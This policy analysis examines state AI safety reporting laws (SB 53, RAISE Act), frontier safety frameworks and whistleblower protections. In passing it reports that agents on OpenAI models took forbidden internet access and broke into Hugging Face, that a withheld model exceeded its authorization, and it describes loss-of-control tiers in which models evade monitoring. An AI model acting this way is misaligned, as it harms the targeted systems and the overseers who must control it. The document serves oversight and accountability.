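The range matters because Anthropic's central estimate in August would, on its own, have suggested that the company had not reached a factor of two, while the range would have shown that it might have.

Heavier duties could make companies less candid, though. An engineer who writes that a dangerous threshold has "plausibly" been crossed creates a document that the state may later use against the company. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, cites the company's own report about disabled monitoring. Lawyers might therefore soften assessments or keep doubts out of writing. Minimum requirements can make a company run a test, but they cannot easily make it record what its staff really think the result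 means.

Arnold and Llerena suggest setting clear confidentiality rules and letting companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. Confidentiality probably helps, since Anthropic was more open about its uncertainty in the version it shared privately with METR. But METR cannot fine anyone, so the same company might be more guarded with a state. Anonymity has a bigger drawback, because an official who learns that an unnamed developer has doubled its rate of progress cannot do much about it. It might still work for statistics about minor failures.

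Mowshowitz endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. This could fill the gaps in METR's assessment and would give the information directly to the federal government. But a subpoena works best when lawmakers already know which company to ask and what to ask about, and in this case they knew because Anthropic had given METR access.

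New York could set minimum contents for these summaries without a new law. Morrison Foerster notes that the office administering the RAISE Act may impose additional reporting requirements to further safety and transparency. On the default schedule, the first New York summaries would arrive around the end of March 2027, so the office has a few months to decide what they should contain. In California, the legislature would have to amend SB 53 to set minimum contents.

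## Public transparency reports and safety frameworks

Developers must publish their frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports, so any federal official can read them without a state's permission. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, however, are confidential.

### What a framework must cover

In SB 53, the California Legislature lists ten subjects. A large developer must describe how it approaches:

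1. using national, international and industry standards
2. setting and testing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards in response to those tests
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using outside assessors
6. updating the framework, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to owe a new report
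7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that its staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The thresholds are the most useful part for an official watching for a jump in capability, because they show in advance what a company would treat as alarming. But the law does not set the thresholds or require any particular test.

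A developer must follow its framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A company could therefore raise a threshold on June 1, release a model on June 10, and tell the public about the new threshold on July 1.

Some companies now keep two safety frameworks. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53 in May 2026. It still uses its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI gives a sensible reason for keeping both: the older document does not depend on legal compute thresholds and can go beyond what the law requires.

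Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of a watchdog group, the Midas Project, describes Anthropic's legal document as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, the state can enforce only the vaguer promises in the legal document.

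OpenAI's legal framework is also narrow on internal use. OpenAI wrote that its assessment of the risk of a model getting around oversight covers models it has released and "in some cases" models it uses internally. On a plain reading, this does not commit OpenAI to assessing whether an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon.

### What a transparency report must contain

Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

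Large developers must add summaries of four things:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- other steps they took to follow the framework for that model.

A developer can put all this in a system card, the longer document about testing and safety that companies often publish with a new model. SB 53 does not specify how detailed the summaries must be.

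A developer may redact either document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, so readers can usually tell that something is missing. But the developer decides what is "necessary", and no official has to approve a redaction.

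SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This exception would probably protect a company that ran careful tests and wrongly reported that its model could not help with a biological weapon, but probably not one that ignored contrary results from its own testers.

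The exception applies only to statements. A developer that honestly misread its own framework could still be liable for failing to follow it.

### Reports arrive with the release

A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it "deploys" a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so a developer can let the federal testing center CAISI examine a model without having to publish a report. A developer that uses a model only inside the company never has to publish a report on it.

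In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a newer version of its Astra model. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Officials would want to know about a model that exceeds its instructions, especially if staff kept using it. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for models that a company releases, so the public learned about this one because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

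A released product can also improve sharply without a new report. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google said the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that new model.

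If so, the public had used an undocumented model for seven days. Google's explanation would also be troubling, because it would mean that a company can more than double a model's score by changing how it runs the model, and then argue that it has not modified the model. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change qualifies.

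*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes public reports on models that companies use internally. Developers could base these reports on the confidential summaries they already send to the state and redact the sensitive parts, which would add little cost. The paper concedes that a developer could understate a risk if no outsider can check its account, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because regulators could later use the written record against the company.

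### What officials could learn from the GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The release is a good test case for public reports because the company announced a substantial increase in capability.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two ratings for hacking ability, High and, above that, Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the start of the system card that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. It had rated GPT-5.6, released two months earlier, as High.

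A federal analyst could therefore learn on release day that OpenAI considered the new model much more dangerous than the last, and could compare their test scores. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on one hacking test, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym, which OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. At launch, OpenAI limited Astra to defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, and planned to give trusted users broader access later.

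OpenAI also kept updating the card. On September 22 it added a note that it had revised some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, along with Astra's results on the new versions. A week later it added an appendix about "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra.

Public reporting has limits, though. Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench shows that its ability exceeds what the benchmark can measure, but not by how much. The analyst also could not repeat the tests with the safeguards removed, which CAISI's evaluators can do if a developer agrees. SB 53 does not require a company to disclose how much computing power it used, when the new ability first appeared, or whether it already has a stronger model.

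Officials had received an earlier warning. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on tests over the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The August notice came 27 days before the release and within days of the tests, well inside the 15 days that California normally allows for an incident report. But the notice was voluntary, and OpenAI could have waited until September 3 and still met SB 53's deadline for the transparency report.

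### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made its first public complaint under SB 53 in February 2026, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated High for hacking ability. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the complaint was that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a model rated High to have safeguards against deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

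OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It argued that those safeguards were necessary only if a model with High hacking ability could also work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such independence in indirect tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence.

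Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher adds that two other outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently, so the company could not be sure the new one lacked that ability.

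OpenAI's timing weakens its case because it explained its reading in the safety report published with the model, when it could have clarified the framework beforehand. If a company can decide what a rule means when the rule becomes inconvenient, officials can't rely on the published version to predict what the company will do. Still, a court might accept that the sentence had two reasonable meanings.

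California's attorney general enforces SB 53. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The dispute over OpenAI's "Critical" level

The Hugging Face breach in July started a more serious argument. OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of a model that reached Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. The two models behind the breach were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and an unreleased model.

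*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three critics who thought the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold. Calvin pointed to the internal model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, noted that the agents had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

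Johnston also saw a possible defense for OpenAI. The threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the breach may not have involved the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. He was more critical of the safeguards at issue in February, when OpenAI said its model could not work independently for long, because these models reportedly did so for days.

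OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. It said that the incident was unprecedented and that it would publish a technical report after a review. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* discussed the breach and Astra's possible Critical rating as separate developments, and described plans for better security, monitoring and alignment research. OpenAI later described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, which implies that it did not give that rating to either model in the breach.

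This does not settle whether the unreleased model had Critical ability. If it did, outsiders learned of the jump in ability from a break-in, about six weeks before OpenAI first rated a model Critical.

California also probably could not enforce the promise to halt. By July OpenAI had named a different document as its framework under SB 53, and Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. The attorney general could cite OpenAI's statement in its SB 53 framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". He could also argue that breaking the promise made it a misleading statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk. Even if these arguments succeeded, a short pause might have been enough, because OpenAI had promised to halt only until it had specified the right safeguards.

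### The complaint about missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the complaint concerned the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full model in July, and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's legal framework names four risk categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to Forlini, none of the three system cards had a section matching these categories or gave the model a risk tier in any of them.

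OpenAI again said it was confident that it was complying. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements.

The complaint is weaker than it first appears if it rests only on what OpenAI promised, because OpenAI does not clearly promise in the legal framework to publish a tier for every model. It wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has not written any for harmful manipulation, and it called most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

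The Midas Project has a better argument under the statute. A large developer must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, including the results. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made that estimate for Astra, the transparency report should have summarized it, and if it did not, it may have failed to follow its framework. OpenAI could respond that the alignment tests in the system card were the summary, even without the heading or the tier.

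The cyber tier would have added little, because the framework defines its top cyber tier in almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. But The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so readers could not infer that tier from a Preparedness Framework rating. At the middle tier for loss of control, a model does the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection. At the top tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. Officials most need to hear about changes like a move from the middle tier to the top.

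California has not publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over any of these complaints. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach and broader monitoring of whether the industry follows state law. The state's November lawsuit comes closer to the Midas Project's argument. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but the state sued under general laws rather than SB 53.

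### Studies of the frameworks

Nobody appears to have published a full scorecard of developers against SB 53's requirements. The closest is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. It appeared just before the law took effect, and its criteria differ from the law's ten subjects.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, studied how frameworks change. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 individual commitments, then checked whether each company's own account of the revision would have told a reader about each important change. For eight of the pairs, the company had published such an account. Those pairs contained 392 material changes:

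| How the company's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Named the commitment or its general type, but not what changed or in which direction | 134 | 34% |
| Did not identify it at all | 118 | 30% |

Across all twelve pairs, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Their accounts of the changes did not fully identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

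SB 53's rule on justifying changes does not seem to have helped so far. Companies did not fully identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show a trend. Zhu also relied on AI models for much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. When he had two other AI models recode a sample of 50, their figures were a few points lower than his.

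Two of his examples directly concern what the federal government can see. Google DeepMind defined its threshold for AI that speeds up research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In a later version it removed the number and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An official who reads that a model is below the threshold can no longer tell what speed-up that rules out. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling "external research and government access" when it replaced the first version of its Preparedness Framework. It kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned the dropped commitment.

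Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction. Compliance would take little effort, since a marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of the required information, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions.

### Public documents and private filings

Developers already publish so much that the federal government may not need a private filing. Federal agencies, university researchers, rival companies and foreign governments can all read a system card on the day it appears, and many readers catch more mistakes than a few officials can. The Midas Project noticed the missing risk tiers within days of Astra's release, and no outsider could have noticed a similar gap in a confidential summary. Ziosi and colleagues also expect California's experience to provide evidence for federal policy.

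For models already on sale, a good system card may well be more useful than the short confidential summary that SB 53 allows. But when capabilities jump, a private filing can cover a model that the company has not released, as the 2024 Commerce proposal would have done. It can also include details that a company would be right to keep from the public, such as exactly how a model broke into a protected network. SB 53 lets a developer redact such details for national security reasons, but it gives the federal officials responsible for national security, who most need those details, no right to see the unredacted version.

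Public thresholds can also make companies less candid. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced a costly slowdown. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. A confidential report of raw test results would put less pressure on a company, as long as the results did not automatically trigger a pause.

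California's investigators found public material inadequate. In the November complaint, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He wanted detailed information about every incident the company knew of, including ones it had never made public.

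## Whistleblower channels

A company decides what goes into its incident reports, risk summaries and system cards. An employee who thinks it has left something out can report the omission to the government, and SB 53 limits the company's power to prevent or punish this. The employee can report directly to a federal agency rather than through a state office, so a warning could reach Washington in a day.

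### Who can report, and to whom

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". People who test models for dangerous abilities would almost certainly qualify, but other jobs are less clear. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the example of information security staff. They could qualify because, for this part of the Act, a critical safety incident includes unauthorized access to model weights that causes a loss of property, and anyone who guards a company's data helps to manage that risk. On a narrower reading, only the safety team counts, or only some of its members, and a court may have to decide which reading is correct.

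The employee must also have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows either that the developer has violated SB 53, for example by not following its published framework, or that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

Reasonable cause does not require proof, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected. But the danger has to be large enough to meet the statutory definition. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently be too small, and that hundreds of deaths at different times might not count because they would not come from a single incident. The definition also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs, however much damage they do.

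An employee who meets these conditions can tell:

- the attorney general
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether "Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or the federal one. It is almost certainly California's, because the Act also requires the Attorney General to report to the state legislature. "Federal authority" is harder to interpret because SB 53 does not define it. The term should include the FBI and CAISI, but Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI both doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress.

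CAISI would be a sensible place to report a jump in capability, since its evaluators could test the model if the developer agreed. However, the Institute for Law & AI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, and that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. An employee's disclosure could therefore be fully protected but go to an office that is unsure how to respond.

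### The hotline and the internal process

Before SB 53, the California attorney general's office ran a whistleblower hotline for possible violations of state or federal law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. SB 53 lets covered employees also use it to report catastrophic dangers. The office refers calls to the appropriate government authority, and California's Labor Code requires both to keep the caller's identity and information confidential during the initial review.

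Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable" internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those the employee has accused of wrongdoing. A board could then learn about a dangerous new ability that managers had played down.

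Under SB 53, an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the internal reporting process, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the process correctly and still have no claim under the law's whistleblower section if the company identified and fired them. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies could often identify the person, especially if few employees have access to the process. SB 53 doesn't forbid companies to try, or to put their own lawyers in charge of the process.

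### Protection from retaliation

SB 53 bans policies and contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Secrecy agreements have been a problem in the industry. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

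A frontier developer could not now use such an agreement to stop a covered employee from reporting to a federal agency. The Act does not specifically address companies taking back equity, though a court might treat that as retaliation. It also does not mention former employees, who might have trouble relying on it.

An employee who sues must first show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action, which is the ordinary civil standard. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons.

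This matters because the two sides often disagree about the reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. In a case under SB 53, the timing would help an employee with the first step, and the company would then have to prove its explanation. But child-safety concerns would rarely involve a catastrophic risk, so this executive might not have been able to use the rule.

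A court can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and the order remains in force during an appeal. When deciding whether to issue the order, the court must consider whether retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. The court can also award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

Luskin objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay or other damages, but the Institute for Law & AI expects employees to be able to claim damages under California's existing labor law. Luskin accepts that California employees can also sue for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, an older kind of claim that does not depend on SB 53's definitions.

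California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. An employee's lawsuit is a stronger deterrent than this fine.

### Contractors and employees outside the covered group

SB 53's whistleblower section protects only employees. AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, so some of the first people to see a dangerous ability may have no protection. The Institute for Law & AI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they count as employees. Staff of independent evaluators such as METR would find this argument much harder to make.

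Employees outside the covered group can still rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who reports information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of law. The report must go to a government agency or to someone at the company who has authority over the employee or the power to deal with the problem. SB 53 expressly preserves this protection.

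The general whistleblower law became more useful when SB 53 turned some of the companies' safety promises into legal duties. An engineer or a salesperson can now report that a company missed a deadline for an incident report, misled the public about a catastrophic risk or ignored its own framework. But if a company removes a commitment from its framework, breaking that commitment usually stops being a violation that staff can report.

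### An engineer sees a sudden gain

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains training software for a large frontier developer and has no safety duties. In February 2027, the engineer sees that a new internal model can break into well-defended test networks that the previous version could not. Nobody is hurt, the model has deceived no one, and the company has broken no law. The engineer sends the results to CAISI, and the company fires the engineer for disclosing confidential information.

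The engineer is probably not a covered employee, so SB 53's special protection does not apply. Section 1102.5 does not help either, because it protects reports of violations and no violation occurred. The engineer might still sue for wrongful discharge, but the outcome would be very uncertain.

A member of the safety team who sent the same results would be a covered employee, but would still need reasonable cause to believe that the company's work posed a specific and substantial danger. Evidence that the model could attack a power grid without human oversight might be enough. If the results instead showed that the model had become better at AI research, the employee would have to explain how faster research could lead to one of the disasters in the statute.

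The first engineer would be better protected if the company had promised in its framework to assess every model before wide internal use, and the engineer had good reason to think the company had skipped the assessment. Section 1102.5 would then protect the engineer for reporting the broken promise, and the test results could serve as evidence. But an engineer outside the safety team may not know whether the company did the assessment.

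In practice, the safest course would probably be to tell a colleague on the safety team. Officials would then hear about the gain only if that colleague was also worried enough to report it.

### The September 2025 amendments

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected many more people. A version that Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection staff analyzed in July 2025 still covered contractors. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers, and amendments between September 2 and 5 replaced dozens of lines with narrower wording. Bommasani and colleagues had favored wider coverage in their California study three months earlier.

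Two groups that had supported an early draft were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, told the newspaper that the narrower coverage threatened transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a particular risk would cause enough damage.

Rosenberg is right that the threshold is high, but an employee needs only reasonable cause and does not have to prove that harm will occur. The San Francisco Public Press also overstated the problem when it described employees as unprotected until harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but these incidents only define which employees are covered. A covered employee can report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

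Senator Wiener made roughly this point in November 2025, saying he thought the protection applied "before or after" harm. He also called it a bold step to protect reports about practices that may not violate any law. This protection was new for California's general whistleblower law, but federal laws on aviation, cars and railroads already protected such reports, as did a California law on health care.

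Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage as a compromise. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that AI companies had legitimate worries about their trade secrets. The worry about trade secrets is a good argument against protecting public leaks, but a weaker one against protecting confidential reports to the attorney general or a federal agency, because rivals would not see them.

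Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a blog post, criticizes the whistleblower provisions from the opposite direction, arguing that they have "serious side-effects" and that California already had significant protections. The second point is correct for reports of illegal conduct, but SB 53 adds the most protection for reports of dangerous capabilities that break no law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Morrison Foerster confirms. But the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is in some ways better suited to AI than SB 53. It protects people who reasonably believe that an employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal. It also protects contractors, and the danger can be to a single person.

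If the engineer in the example worked in New York, their job title would not matter and they would not need to show a risk of more than 50 casualties. They would still have to connect the hacking results to a real danger. Section 740 also generally requires employees to try to raise the problem with their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent and serious danger. The law would mainly help people who work in New York, so two engineers who saw the same test results could have different rights if they worked in different states.

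Illinois has a comparable general law, apart from any protections in its frontier AI law, SB 315. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law could remove these differences. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025. Legisletter's bill-tracking page *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, showed no action since the Senate referred the bill to a committee the day it was introduced.

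Under the bill, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Workers who faced retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. Luskin says the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It would also ban agreements that force workers to take retaliation disputes to private arbitration.

| | SB 53's special protection | California's general law | New York's general law | Proposed federal Act |
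|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors |
| **Dangers that break no law** | Catastrophic risks only | None | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | A company's failure to respond to substantial and specific dangers, including to national security |

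The bill's reference to national security would make it easier to report a jump in hacking ability, because the worker would not have to predict a particular number of deaths. But the bill also refers to a company's "failure to appropriately respond." If testers discovered a dangerous ability on Monday and one of them told the government on Tuesday, the company could use that wording to argue that it had not yet had time to respond. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), a proposal by the AI policy organizations AIWI and CARMA, recommends removing the wording.

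In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. It is unclear whether the amendment survived. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from the same month, includes a section on whistleblowers and provisions that would displace state laws.

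### How insiders spoke out in 2026

The best-known warnings of 2026 came from people leaving AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Coxon said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

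Resigning publicly attracts attention but is a poor way to tell officials about a particular capability. Accusing a company of recklessness does not explain what its newest model can do, and a confidentiality agreement may bar the former employee from disclosing that publicly. People who resign also lose access to later test results. An employee who reported to a federal agency could include the test results and stay in the job.

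Other insiders may prefer to speak to journalists anonymously. SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency, so they depend on the company not identifying them. A leak can reach federal officials quickly, but officials may be unable to verify it, and foreign governments can read it too.

Some insiders go to lawmakers. Senator Chuck Grassley said that AI whistleblowers had already come to him (*Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, 2025). In a September 16, 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI and its allies cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" from that summer as a reason for binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). The letter does not identify the whistleblowers or say whether any had contacted a government agency.

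A protected disclosure could have been useful in the Hugging Face breach. A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' forbidden internet access in late May 2026, about seven weeks before the public heard of the attack. A covered employee could have told CAISI or the FBI then, but might have struggled to show reasonable cause to believe the danger was as large as the statute requires. The employee's position would have been much safer with evidence that OpenAI was not following its SB 53 framework.

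There is no public example of anyone using SB 53's channel to report a danger. But California exempts these reports from its public records law, so someone may have made one without the public knowing.

Beginning January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the employee disclosures the office has reviewed since the previous report. The report goes to the Legislature and the Governor, and must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, a company's trade secrets or national security.

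There are so few large developers that even a short description could reveal which company an employee works for, so the attorney general's yearly report may contain little more than totals. It need not count disclosures from employees outside the covered group, and it would omit disclosures made only to a federal agency. If an employee told the attorney general in February 2027 about a sudden gain in capability, the report might not mention it until January 2028.

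## Who receives the reports, who may see them and whether they reach Washington

A developer's incident reports and internal-use risk summaries go to a state office and stay there unless an official decides to pass them on, but an employee can take a warning straight to a federal agency.

### The recipients in California, New York and Illinois

California developers file reports with Cal OES, the agency that manages the state's response to disasters. Cal OES runs its reporting portal under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which was still writing procedures for extreme AI risks in August 2026. Staff must review incident reports from developers but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

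That choice could matter for incidents that no frontier developer has to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one device to the next. If criminals released such a worm, officials might first hear of it from a victim or a security researcher. New York's law also lets officials decide whether to read what a victim or researcher sends them.

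Cal OES does not appear to have published how many people work on SB 53. It has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the November 2026 guide to the law by Ziosi and colleagues. Two other contributors to the guide have moved to companies the law probably covers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI.

New York's reports go to the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office, a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, was announced on September 21, 2026. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. It is unclear how many people have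 joined since, or who will be the permanent director.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers must register by January 1, 2027. The office does not appear to have published draft rules by early December, so developers will probably start reporting with only the text of the Act to guide them.

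The Act requires large developers to pay all of the office's costs, each contributing a proportionate share. The office can therefore hire specialists without competing with schools and hospitals for tax money, although the few companies that pay will have a strong interest in keeping it small. SB 53 does not give Cal OES funding from developers.

In Illinois, developers must send their internal-use summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and must report critical safety incidents to both that agency and the state's attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These duties begin on January 1, 2028, later than New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

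### Powers and penalties

Cal OES and DIGIT will receive nearly the same documents, but DIGIT has more power to ask for better ones:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| **Can the receiving office make rules?** | Only to accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's | Yes, for the whole Act |
| **Can it demand more information?** | The Act gives it no such power | Probably, if it makes a rule |
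| **Can it fine a company itself?** | No | Only over disclosure statements and unpaid fees |
| **Who enforces the reporting duties?** | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court |
| **Maximum penalty for breaking them** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
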